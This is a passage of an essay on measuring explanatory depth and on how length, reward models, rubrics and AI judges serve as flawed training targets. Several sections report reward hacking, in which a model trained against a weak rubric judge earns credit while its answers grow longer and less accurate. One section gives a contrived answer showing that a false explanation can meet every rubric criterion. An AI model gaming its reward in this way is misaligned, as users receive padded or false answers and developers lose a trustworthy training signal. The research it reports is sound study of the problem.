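Covering more subjects doesn't make an explanation deeper. If someone joins Galileo's law to a law about gases, the combined law applies to more things but explains no better why a stone took three seconds to fall. Being right only in scattered cases doesn't add much depth either. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a contrived formula that gives the right falling time only from certain heights, and compare it to a stopped watch. They require an explanation to hold for all values close to the actual ones.

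They don't reduce depth to a single number, and they acknowledge that depth can conflict with accuracy. A cook in Denver can predict the thermometer reading from the altitude explanation, but not from the pressure explanation.

### Which details to leave out

If every added variable answers another question, the deepest explanation of anything might be a description of all its particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* attributes this objection to Franklin-Hall and Weslake. It also gives an example in which finer detail seems to make an explanation worse. Smoking explains most cases of lung cancer, but any single chemical in the smoke explains only some. *Explanatory Depth*, posted online in 2022, defends the view that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it.

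Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008) proposes a way to remove excess detail from an explanation. We start with the full physical story of how an event happened, then delete or weaken every part that wasn't needed for it to happen. The exact path of a rock affects how a window shatters but not whether it shatters, so an explanation of why the window broke should omit it. Strevens wants the result to be as general as possible while staying accurate and cohesive. Cohesion rules out explanations such as "a rock or a sonic boom hit it", which join unrelated causes.

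The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book gives "hints of measures, but no measures", because it never explains how to measure these three virtues or weigh them against each other. Hitchcock and Woodward's account is easier to turn into a test because anyone can count correct answers. The test can still borrow from Strevens by fixing the outcome in advance. If the outcome is whether the window breaks, a description of every molecule earns no credit for predicting where each piece of glass will land.

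### A test for depth

A test based on Hitchcock and Woodward's account could work as follows:

1. Choose the outcome to explain.
2. Ask experts to write many what-if questions about it, with known answers. Some of the changes should make no difference to the outcome.
3. Give the explanation and a random sample of the questions to one group of readers, and only the questions to another group.
4. Subtract the second group's share of correct answers from the first group's.

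The table applies five such questions to the boiling water.

| Where or how would the water boil? | Correct answer | Pressure explanation | Altitude explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a higher mountain | At a lower temperature | Right | Right |
| At sea level, in a jar with most of the air pumped out | At a lower temperature | Right | No answer |
| On the mountain, in a pressure cooker | At a higher temperature | Right | No answer |
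| In an airliner at 11,000 metres | At about 93°C, because the cabin is pressurised | Right, given the cabin pressure | Wrong |
| With salt in it | At a slightly higher temperature | No answer | No answer |

The pressure explanation answers four questions and the altitude explanation answers one. Adding that dissolved salt makes it harder for water to turn into vapour would answer the fifth and make the pressure explanation deeper.

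The test needs a group without the explanation because readers may already know the subject. Prior knowledge is a serious problem if the readers are language models, which can already answer many questions about boiling water. The test would then need invented systems whose rules the model could learn only from the explanation. An explanation could also score well by listing answers, so the questions would have to be secret and too numerous for it to answer them all.

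The test also applies to some explanations that don't involve causes. Hitchcock and Woodward cite Mark Steiner's proposal that an explanatory proof lets a reader see how the theorem changes when the mathematical object changes. A mathematician could write questions about those changes as easily as a physicist could write questions about boiling.

It works much less well for essays, fiction and personal advice. An essay on why Rome fell makes claims about what would have happened otherwise, but historians dispute them, so there is no agreed answer to check the essay against. A novel can be deep without explaining any event, for instance by making a reader recognise a motive they had never admitted to. Good career advice may depend on finding out what someone cares about, so the best reply may be a question. Here people have to judge depth directly or measure something else instead.

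### Length as a proxy

Length has usually been the proxy for depth, often unintentionally. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can produce superficial features such as extra words more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training tends to favour those features.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, then compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. In this comparison, only 2% of the rise in reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversations, and 53% for technical questions, whose answers were already near the length limit before training.

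Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, language models acting as raters preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. For conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. The raters may have favoured length themselves. But training on length must have changed something else too, because choosing the longest of eight conversational replies from the original model gave even longer text but won only 52% of the time.

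A ranking can reward length in the same way. AlpacaEval was an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% when told to be concise. They fitted a formula that predicted the odds of winning from separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9–51.6% and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

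The correction did not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Agreement with Chatbot Arena also can't show that a ranking measures depth, because Arena users may have favoured superficial features.

### What newer judges prefer

Later work has looked at features besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while trying to keep everything else the same. Their example of vagueness is almost a test of depth. One answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version makes more claims but gives no mechanism: exercise "helps with weight, improves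 body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

Four reward models disagreed with most human raters on more than half of the pairs of answers that tested vagueness or jargon. Across all the features tested, the degree of exaggeration had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers used jargon, the people who labelled the data had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one. Adding training examples in which the exaggerated answer was rejected reduced overall disagreement with human raters from 39.4% to 32.5%.

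AI judges now differ considerably in how they treat length, so it is out of date to assume that any given judge prefers the longest answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models preferred answers padded with filler, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All of them usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and a judge's score was at most 0.15, and GPT-5 earned no extra credit for writing two to four times as much as smaller specialised models. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that leading reward models still have biases, and that a reward model may favour the writing style of the model it was built from.

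### What happens when length is penalised

Developers can subtract a penalty for length from the reward, but this may damage other qualities. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way. Its answers got shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The penalty was responsible, since the same training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

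The covariance rule suggests a reason. If the penalty is λ for each unit of length, it changes the initial pressure on any quality by

−λ × covariance(quality, length).

If the starting model's more cautious answers are longer, the length penalty makes them rarer, which could explain the overconfidence. If its deeper explanations are also longer on average, the penalty makes those rarer too.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere. Most tests score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can rule out a new problem, because training changes which answers the model gives. They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of its answers.

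### Longer reasoning and better thinking

Reasoning models write a long working text, called a *trace*, before they answer. People often use its length to measure how much thinking the model has done. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) questions the underlying assumption that harder problems get longer traces.

Some models are less accurate when their reasoning traces are long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's attempts at a set of mathematics problems into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best tenths, which were shorter than average, and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right in its longest tenth, only a few points below its peak. However, harder problems may produce both longer traces and more errors, so this comparison doesn't show that extra length causes mistakes.

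*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) removed this problem by comparing attempts at the same question. Across ten models, shorter traces still tended to be more accurate. Failed lines of reasoning seemed to be one cause, because deleting them from traces that had led to wrong answers made the models' subsequent answers much more accurate.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan but expressed it at different lengths. For models trained to reason, length made almost no difference to accuracy. Where longer traces did help, the extra text often checked the result, for example by substituting the answer back into the problem. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), by contrast, longer traces contained more repetition, and many of the longest were stuck in loops.

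Cutting traces short is therefore a crude remedy. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tested length limits on competition mathematics problems and found that discarding traces longer than 10,000 to 12,000 words improved accuracy, while a limit of 5,000 words or less sharply reduced it because some of the longer traces contained necessary reasoning.

All these experiments measure thinking by the final answer. But a model could reach the right answer by a standard method without being able to say what would change if an assumption were different. Researchers could use the what-if test to measure this ability by changing an assumption after the model has answered and asking it to predict the effect without solving the problem again.

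### Learning from writers' edits

For essays and fiction, one alternative to an answer key is to learn from skilled writers' edits. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited. The writers removed clichés, overblown prose and unnecessary exposition. The data also included quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a small reward model to predict these scores and prefer the edited version.

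The reward model chose the better text 74% of the time on average across five datasets, which contained 4,729 comparisons in total. OpenAI's o3 averaged 64% and GPT-4o 41%, while guessing would get 50%. But one dataset is much easier than the others for a model trained this way, because it pairs human writing with AI imitations. The reward model got 99.8% of those comparisons right, and a commercial detector of AI text got all of them right. GPT-4o nearly always chose the imitation, so it got only 7.5% right. Without this dataset, the averages are about 68% for the reward model, 63% for o3 and 49% for GPT-4o. Much of the reward model's lead may therefore come from recognising AI text.

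Lay readers' choices were harder to predict than experts'. Four of the datasets used expert judgements, and the fifth used public votes. The reward model did no better than chance on the public votes, at 51%, while o3 reached about 60%. This suggests that ordinary readers don't particularly want what professional editors supply, but the comparison is indirect because the two groups judged different texts, and public votes may also be noisier.

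Chakrabarty and colleagues then had models write 20 edited versions of each draft and used the reward model to choose the best. Nine professional writers ranked the chosen version against the original and a randomly selected edit. The chosen version averaged a rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Selecting for this reward improved the writing by the experts' standards, at least when choosing among only 20 versions.

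The reward mostly measures prose quality, and a polished paragraph can still be shallow. Another experiment tried to separate prose from content. When models got only a 30-word scene description, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while passages by award-winning authors scored 8.9. When people supplied 150 to 200 words of detailed content, the best models reached about 7.0 and creative writing students scored 8.6. Much of the models' difficulty seems to have been in coming up with content.

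However, the scoring was partly circular. Before this experiment, the researchers retrained the reward model on passages by award-winning authors, all labelled 10, and published work by students, all labelled 7.5. It had therefore learned to rate such writing highly. The models it scored were from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models write.

### How far readers agree

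Disagreement between readers limits what a reward model can learn from them. If 60% of readers prefer one of two essays, even the best possible predictor of individual choices will be right only 60% of the time. Asking more readers identifies the majority more reliably but doesn't make it larger. Under the standard formula for reward models, a 60–40 split puts the preferred essay's reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the other's. If a fifth of readers notice depth and the rest choose the longer essay, the reward will favour length.

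Chakrabarty and colleagues found that when their reward model scored two texts within half a point of each other, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. The low figure may reflect errors in the reward model, disagreement between experts, or both. Either way, the model is much better at telling bad writing from good than good from excellent.

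Most preference datasets have too few raters per item to reveal when raters are split. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgements of answers to open-ended requests, 25 for each item. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one answer well above another when people as a group see no difference, and training will then favour the higher-scored answer for no good reason.

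### Sameness across models

If training keeps favouring the same kind of answer, models may all start to write alike. Jiang and colleagues asked more than 70 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

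In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues' only reference point was answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Typical pairs had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in one of the original experiments. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

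They also repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, so current models still mostly produce the same metaphor for it. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study measured how often people would choose the same metaphor today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

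Whether similar answers suggest shallow thought depends on the question. Every good model should give roughly the same explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. But in fiction or personal advice, a model that gives everyone the same answer is more likely to be repeating something familiar than thinking about the particular case. A reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect this repetition, because a metaphor gets the same score the thousandth time the model uses it as it did the first.

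Changing the request can help without retraining. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers that the judge couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the more unusual metaphors were better.

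## Rubrics and learned judges as training targets

A developer who wants to reward fresh metaphors needs to *operationalise* freshness, which means specifying a procedure that measures it. This is easy, since anyone can ask a model to rate freshness from 1 to 10. Showing that the ratings reflect freshness and not obscurity is much harder, and is again a question of construct validity.

### What makes a measure valid

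Psychologists faced this problem early because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. When a test is meant to predict something observable, such as success in a job, researchers can compare people's test scores with how they do in the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered tests for which no single outcome can serve as the standard. They proposed setting out a *nomological network*, the relations a theory predicts between the quality the test is meant to measure, other qualities and observable behaviour, and then testing those predictions.

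For the depth of explanations, the work might go as follows:

1. Define depth as how many what-if questions an explanation helps readers to answer, and state that length and difficulty are not part of it.
2. Choose several indicators, such as readers' answers to those questions and experienced teachers' ratings.
3. Check that the indicators agree with each other (*convergent validity*).
4. Check that they differ from measures of look-alikes, such as word count and jargon (*discriminant validity*).
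5. Check that they predict what depth should predict, such as whether readers can solve an unfamiliar problem a week later (*predictive validity*).

Suppose the teachers' ratings correlate at 0.5 with the what-if scores and at 0.8 with word count. The ratings agree somewhat with the scores but mostly measure length, so a developer who used them as a reward would probably get longer explanations.

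Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework into computing. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises their seven components of construct validity, two of which bear directly on proxies. A measure has *content validity* if it covers every relevant part of the quality, which a subset proxy by definition doesn't. *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the measure, including the one Goodhart's law describes.

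Researchers often skip these checks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular ones is unknown. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% had any evidence of construct validity, 35% had a comparison to similar benchmarks, and 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same benchmark agreed only moderately.

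One of Bean's examples of a sensible-looking test that can mislead is an exam that forbids calculators. Such exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Invalid tests mislead people when used as benchmarks, and they also change the model when used as rewards.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons don't have to define the quality they want, but part of it can be lost at each stage. Raters may not notice the quality, and their choices don't record their reasons. Later, training with the reward model may produce answers unlike any the raters saw.

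A reward model can fail to learn the quality even if every rater judges perfectly. Suppose raters always choose the deeper of two explanations, and the deeper one is longer in 90 pairs out of 100. A reward model that has learned only to count words will predict 90% of their choices. Pairs in which the deeper explanation is shorter will reveal the mistake, but more pairs with the same mix won't. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on writers' edits may have had a similar fault, since much of its lead seemed to come from recognising AI text.

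*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing judges with edited answers. A valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves quality unchanged and change when a small edit alters quality. Agreement with human choices is weaker evidence of validity. Chen and colleagues found that a procedure using only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in one.

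### Rubrics scored by a model

With a rubric, developers have to say what they want. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the following method:

1. Take a question that has a good reference answer.
2. Have a strong model turn the reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. Have a judge model score 16 answers from the model in training against the criteria, and use the scores as rewards.

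"Rubrics as Rewards" trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. It scored answers either by adding up the weights of the criteria they met or by having a judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

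A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training compared what the judge had in front of it during training.

| Judge's guide | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

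Giving the judge just a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the gain that the best rubric produced over no guide. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so part of the improvement there may be skill at satisfying that judge. The much smaller gain on multiple-choice questions can't be explained this way.

The criteria need to fit the question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", and it did worse. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that general rubrics written by people predicted readers' preferences between research reports little better than chance, while rubrics written for each question did much better. A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), one judge model chose the better answer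 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one. This comparison is somewhat circular, because GPT-5 had graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse.

A quality can also be lost when the verdicts on individual criteria are combined, even if the rubric includes it and the judge assesses it correctly. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum assumes that criteria contribute independently. In an explanation, they often interact. Clarity improves a true explanation but makes a false one more persuasive, and a weighted sum gives it the same credit in both cases.

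Model judges seem to separate criteria about as well as people do. Human graders are prone to a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one trait raises their scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this on two sets of school essays and found that no model judge showed more of it than the more susceptible of the two human raters. But a judge's total score can be more trustworthy than its scores on individual criteria. In *iRULER* (2026), a model judge's agreement with two writing tutors was 0.88 on total scores but ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 on individual criteria.

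### Noise in the verdicts

A judge may also grade the same answer differently the next time. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three models each graded the same 100 answers four times. Even the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, gave 24% of the answers a total score that varied between runs.

This noise matters because training compares answers with each other. Let φ be the share of the variation in single verdicts on a criterion that comes from real differences between answers. If the judge gives *K* verdicts on each answer and the developer averages them, the share rises to

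*K*φ / (1 + (*K* − 1)φ).

If φ is 0.2, real differences account for only 20% of the variation in single verdicts, and the rest is noise, but they account for about 56% of the variation in averages of five. Yin and colleagues used five verdicts and kept a criterion in the reward for a question only if real differences probably accounted for at least half of the variation in its averages. More than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench came from unstable criteria.

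Experts then compared answers from models trained with and without this filter, not knowing which was which. They preferred the answer from the model trained with the filter on 72 of 100 medical questions and the other model's on 9, with the rest tied. On legal and financial questions, the split was 79 to 18. Human preferences between whole answers are better evidence than another rubric score. However, both models had trained on rubrics, so the result doesn't show that either was better than the model before training.

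A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most probable next word, its verdicts varied less, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15% compared with its normal high-effort reasoning.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors by the judge separately from omissions in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, none of them used in training, graded the same answers on the same criteria.

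With the weak judge, the reward rose much faster than the panel's score. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit for criteria that the weak judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They often credited a criterion when the answer met only one of its two requirements, or counted a required claim as stated when the answer only hinted at it.

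Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical model's answers worse in ways the rubric missed. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

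The balance of criteria in the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

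The verdicts without the rubric came from AI models too. The panel had matched medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts usually match each other, but no experts checked its overall preferences. The panel also had instructions to look especially hard for false claims, which probably made it stricter about them than an ordinary reader. The decline was smaller in science, where the panel still preferred the trained model's answers on 37.6% of questions.

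In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that training on rubrics produced the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had measured for reward models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on separate medical questions, with answers scored by both the training judge and a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

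Their remedy was to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single trick would always earn credit. With half of the criteria left out, the science score fell by 16 points instead of 22. Peak scores were only slightly higher, so the method mostly helped models that had trained for too long. A developer who could see the peak would gain nearly as much by stopping training there.

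### Character training

Character training starts from a written description of the assistant that developers want. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model critiques answers in the light of written principles or picks the answer that fits them better. Companies publish few details of how they use such methods to shape character, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version:

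1. Write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. Give the statements to a teacher model and have it answer many prompts in character.
3. Train the student model, which doesn't see the statements, to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
4. Have the student write about its own character and talk with a copy of itself, then train it on 12,000 of these texts.

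They gave three small models 11 different characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. The characters were fairly robust. In one test, the original Llama model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained one wrote the second. A classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the character after the full training, and 0.79 without step 4.

These tests mostly measure manner. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of which traits the students expressed and how coherent they were. Maiya and colleagues warn that their reliance on model-based measures may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters.

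They also ran standard tests that don't depend on a judge of character. One was TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. After training for a candid character that tells people hard truths, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% and Llama's from 45.9% to 42.9%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Qwen's score fell just as much with the loving character, so candour was probably not the cause, but describing a model as truthful did not make it more accurate.

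Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a description with five rules, including being honest, preferring six particular cheeses and favouring America. The first two stages used documents about the rules and examples of answers that followed them. In the last stage, a judge model rewarded answers that fitted the description. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. Their rate of lying on a separate honesty test fell in the first two stages but returned close to its original level after the last.

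This is probably because a judge can identify which cheese an answer recommends, but usually not whether the model believes what it wrote. In character training, a trait can be lost when the teacher or judge translates its description into visible behaviour. Curiosity may become a habit of asking questions, and open-mindedness may become a set of polite phrases. Rewarding conversational receptiveness has the same weakness.

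Asking a model about its character is not a reliable check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. It treated human ratings as the main standard because AI judges may share the biases of the models they rate.

Researchers disagree about how much the wording of the description matters. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is and cites evidence that explaining values works better than listing rules. Khursheed and colleagues found that adding reasons made little difference once later training rewarded breaking the rules.

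### A rubric for a good explanation

Suppose a developer wants good answers to the question of why salt melts ice on a road, and writes four criteria:

1. The answer names a cause.
2. It gives an everyday example.
3. It uses no unexplained technical terms.
4. It says when the effect fails.

A model could then write: "Salt melts ice because it gives off heat when it touches it. That is why a salted path clears while the one next door stays icy. In very cold weather the salt can't make enough heat, so the ice remains." This meets all four criteria, but the explanation is false, because dissolving table salt in water absorbs a little heat.

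The developer adds a fifth criterion, that the cause must be correct. The model now writes: "Salt melts ice because salty water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water. That is why a salted path clears while the one next door stays icy. In very cold weather even salty water freezes." The answer is true and meets all five criteria, but it is still shallow. It nearly restates the fact it should explain, and a reader couldn't use it to work out whether sugar or sand would also melt ice.

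A better answer would say that ice constantly exchanges molecules with the thin film of water on its surface. When salt dissolves in the film, fewer water molecules rejoin the ice, but just as many leave it. A reader can infer that sugar would also melt ice, because it dissolves, and that sand wouldn't.

A sixth criterion could require the answer to explain how the cause works. The judge might then accept "because the salt disrupts the ice", which sounds like a mechanism but explains very little. In about a fifth of the mistaken credits that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, the judge likewise checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. The rubric now covers everything the developer wanted, so the remaining gap comes from how the judge interprets it.

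### When a longer list helps

Whether a new criterion brings a rubric closer to the quality it is meant to measure depends on which answers it excludes. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers meet the first four criteria. This 40% is made up of good answers (5% of all answers), answers that give a false cause (20%), shallow answers (10%) and answers that are bad in some other way (5%). If training strongly favours full marks, the share of good answers approaches 5/40, or 12.5%. Adding a fifth criterion that excludes every false cause raises that share to 5/20, or 25%, and adding a sixth that excludes every shallow answer raises it to 5/10, or 50%.

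If this continued, the list would converge on the quality. That would require a limited number of common faults, criteria that every good answer meets, and a judge that applies them correctly.

Criteria that good answers can fail do harm. Suppose the developer keeps the fifth criterion and adds one that requires three examples. Half of the bad answers meet the new criterion but only a fifth of the good ones do, because good answers tend to be short. The share of good answers among those that pass then falls from 25% to about 12%. Harmful criteria can look reasonable, so criteria are worth testing before use. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares a rubric's criteria with plausible fake ones, such as generic statements about quality, and checks that raters consider the real ones more relevant.

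Mistakes by the judge have a smaller effect at first. If the judge misses one false cause in ten, the fifth criterion raises the share of good answers to about 23% instead of 25%. But the answers it wrongly credits probably share a feature, such as a confident tone, that the model can learn to produce more often. This may be why the weak judge wrongly gave credit more often as training went on.

Some qualities can also fail in too many ways to list. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way the answer might mislead. A longer rubric can therefore come close to measuring whether an answer is complete, but not whether it is correct. A criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every possible error, but the judge then has to find the errors without help from the rubric.

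Developers can also revise the criteria during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that does this using the model's own errors, while *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric beforehand. Revision during training can respond to tricks nobody foresaw. Either method can only remove a fault that some person or model recognises, so a fault that the reviser shares with the judge will remain after every revision.

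### A three-part test for a training target

These experiments suggest three conditions that a good training target should meet:

1. Something other than the judge's impression checks whether the answer is correct.
2. Honest behaviour earns the highest expected score.
3. A measure kept out of training continues to rise along with the trained score.

No experiment has tested the three conditions together, so they are a rule of thumb.

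The correctness check can be an answer key, a program or a reference answer written by an expert. It explains much of the improvement in Gunjal's experiment, and the fall in factual correctness that Mahmoud's panel reported is consistent with its absence. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment in which training with verifiable rewards for problems with exact answers and rubric rewards for open questions worked better than training with either alone. A correctness check can also cover parts of an open-ended answer, such as the dates and quotations in a history essay.

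Proper scoring rules meet the second condition for stated confidence, but many rubrics don't meet it for factual claims. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each expected fact and deducts nothing for errors. Adding a claim that has a 20% chance of matching a criterion then raises the expected score by 0.2 points, however much harm a false claim would do. Deducting points for errors would fix this, but only if something can detect the errors, so this condition partly depends on the correctness check.

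Before training, a developer can look for violations of the second condition by writing the best honest answer they can, then trying to write a worse one that scores higher. The answer about salt giving off heat took only a few minutes to invent.

The third condition catches what the other two miss only if the measure kept out of training doesn't share the reward's omissions. Under Mahmoud's stronger judge, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from about 0.23 to 0.32 and stayed there, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without a rubric. HealthBench uses different questions and criteria written by physicians, but about three-quarters of its weight also goes to criteria that an answer meets by containing something. It could therefore show that the weak judge gave mistaken credit, but not that the rubrics rewarded length at the expense of accuracy.

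Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes fewer resources but has the same limitation. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. It reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a decline in qualities the rubric omits.

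Blind comparisons of whole answers by experts, like those Yin and colleagues ran, are less likely to share a rubric's omissions. But they are expensive, so developers will want to reuse them. If a company trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one the experts liked best, it has selected for the experts' blind spots as well as their judgement. To find out how good that version is, the company needs a new set of questions and preferably different experts.

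## Whether some qualities should stay out of the objective

A company that keeps its expert comparisons out of training preserves them as a check on the result. Some philosophers have a broader reason for leaving certain qualities out of an objective, which is that people can lose such a quality by turning it into a target. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who hoped for museums, operas and long dinners on a European holiday with two friends. But the friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put steps first.

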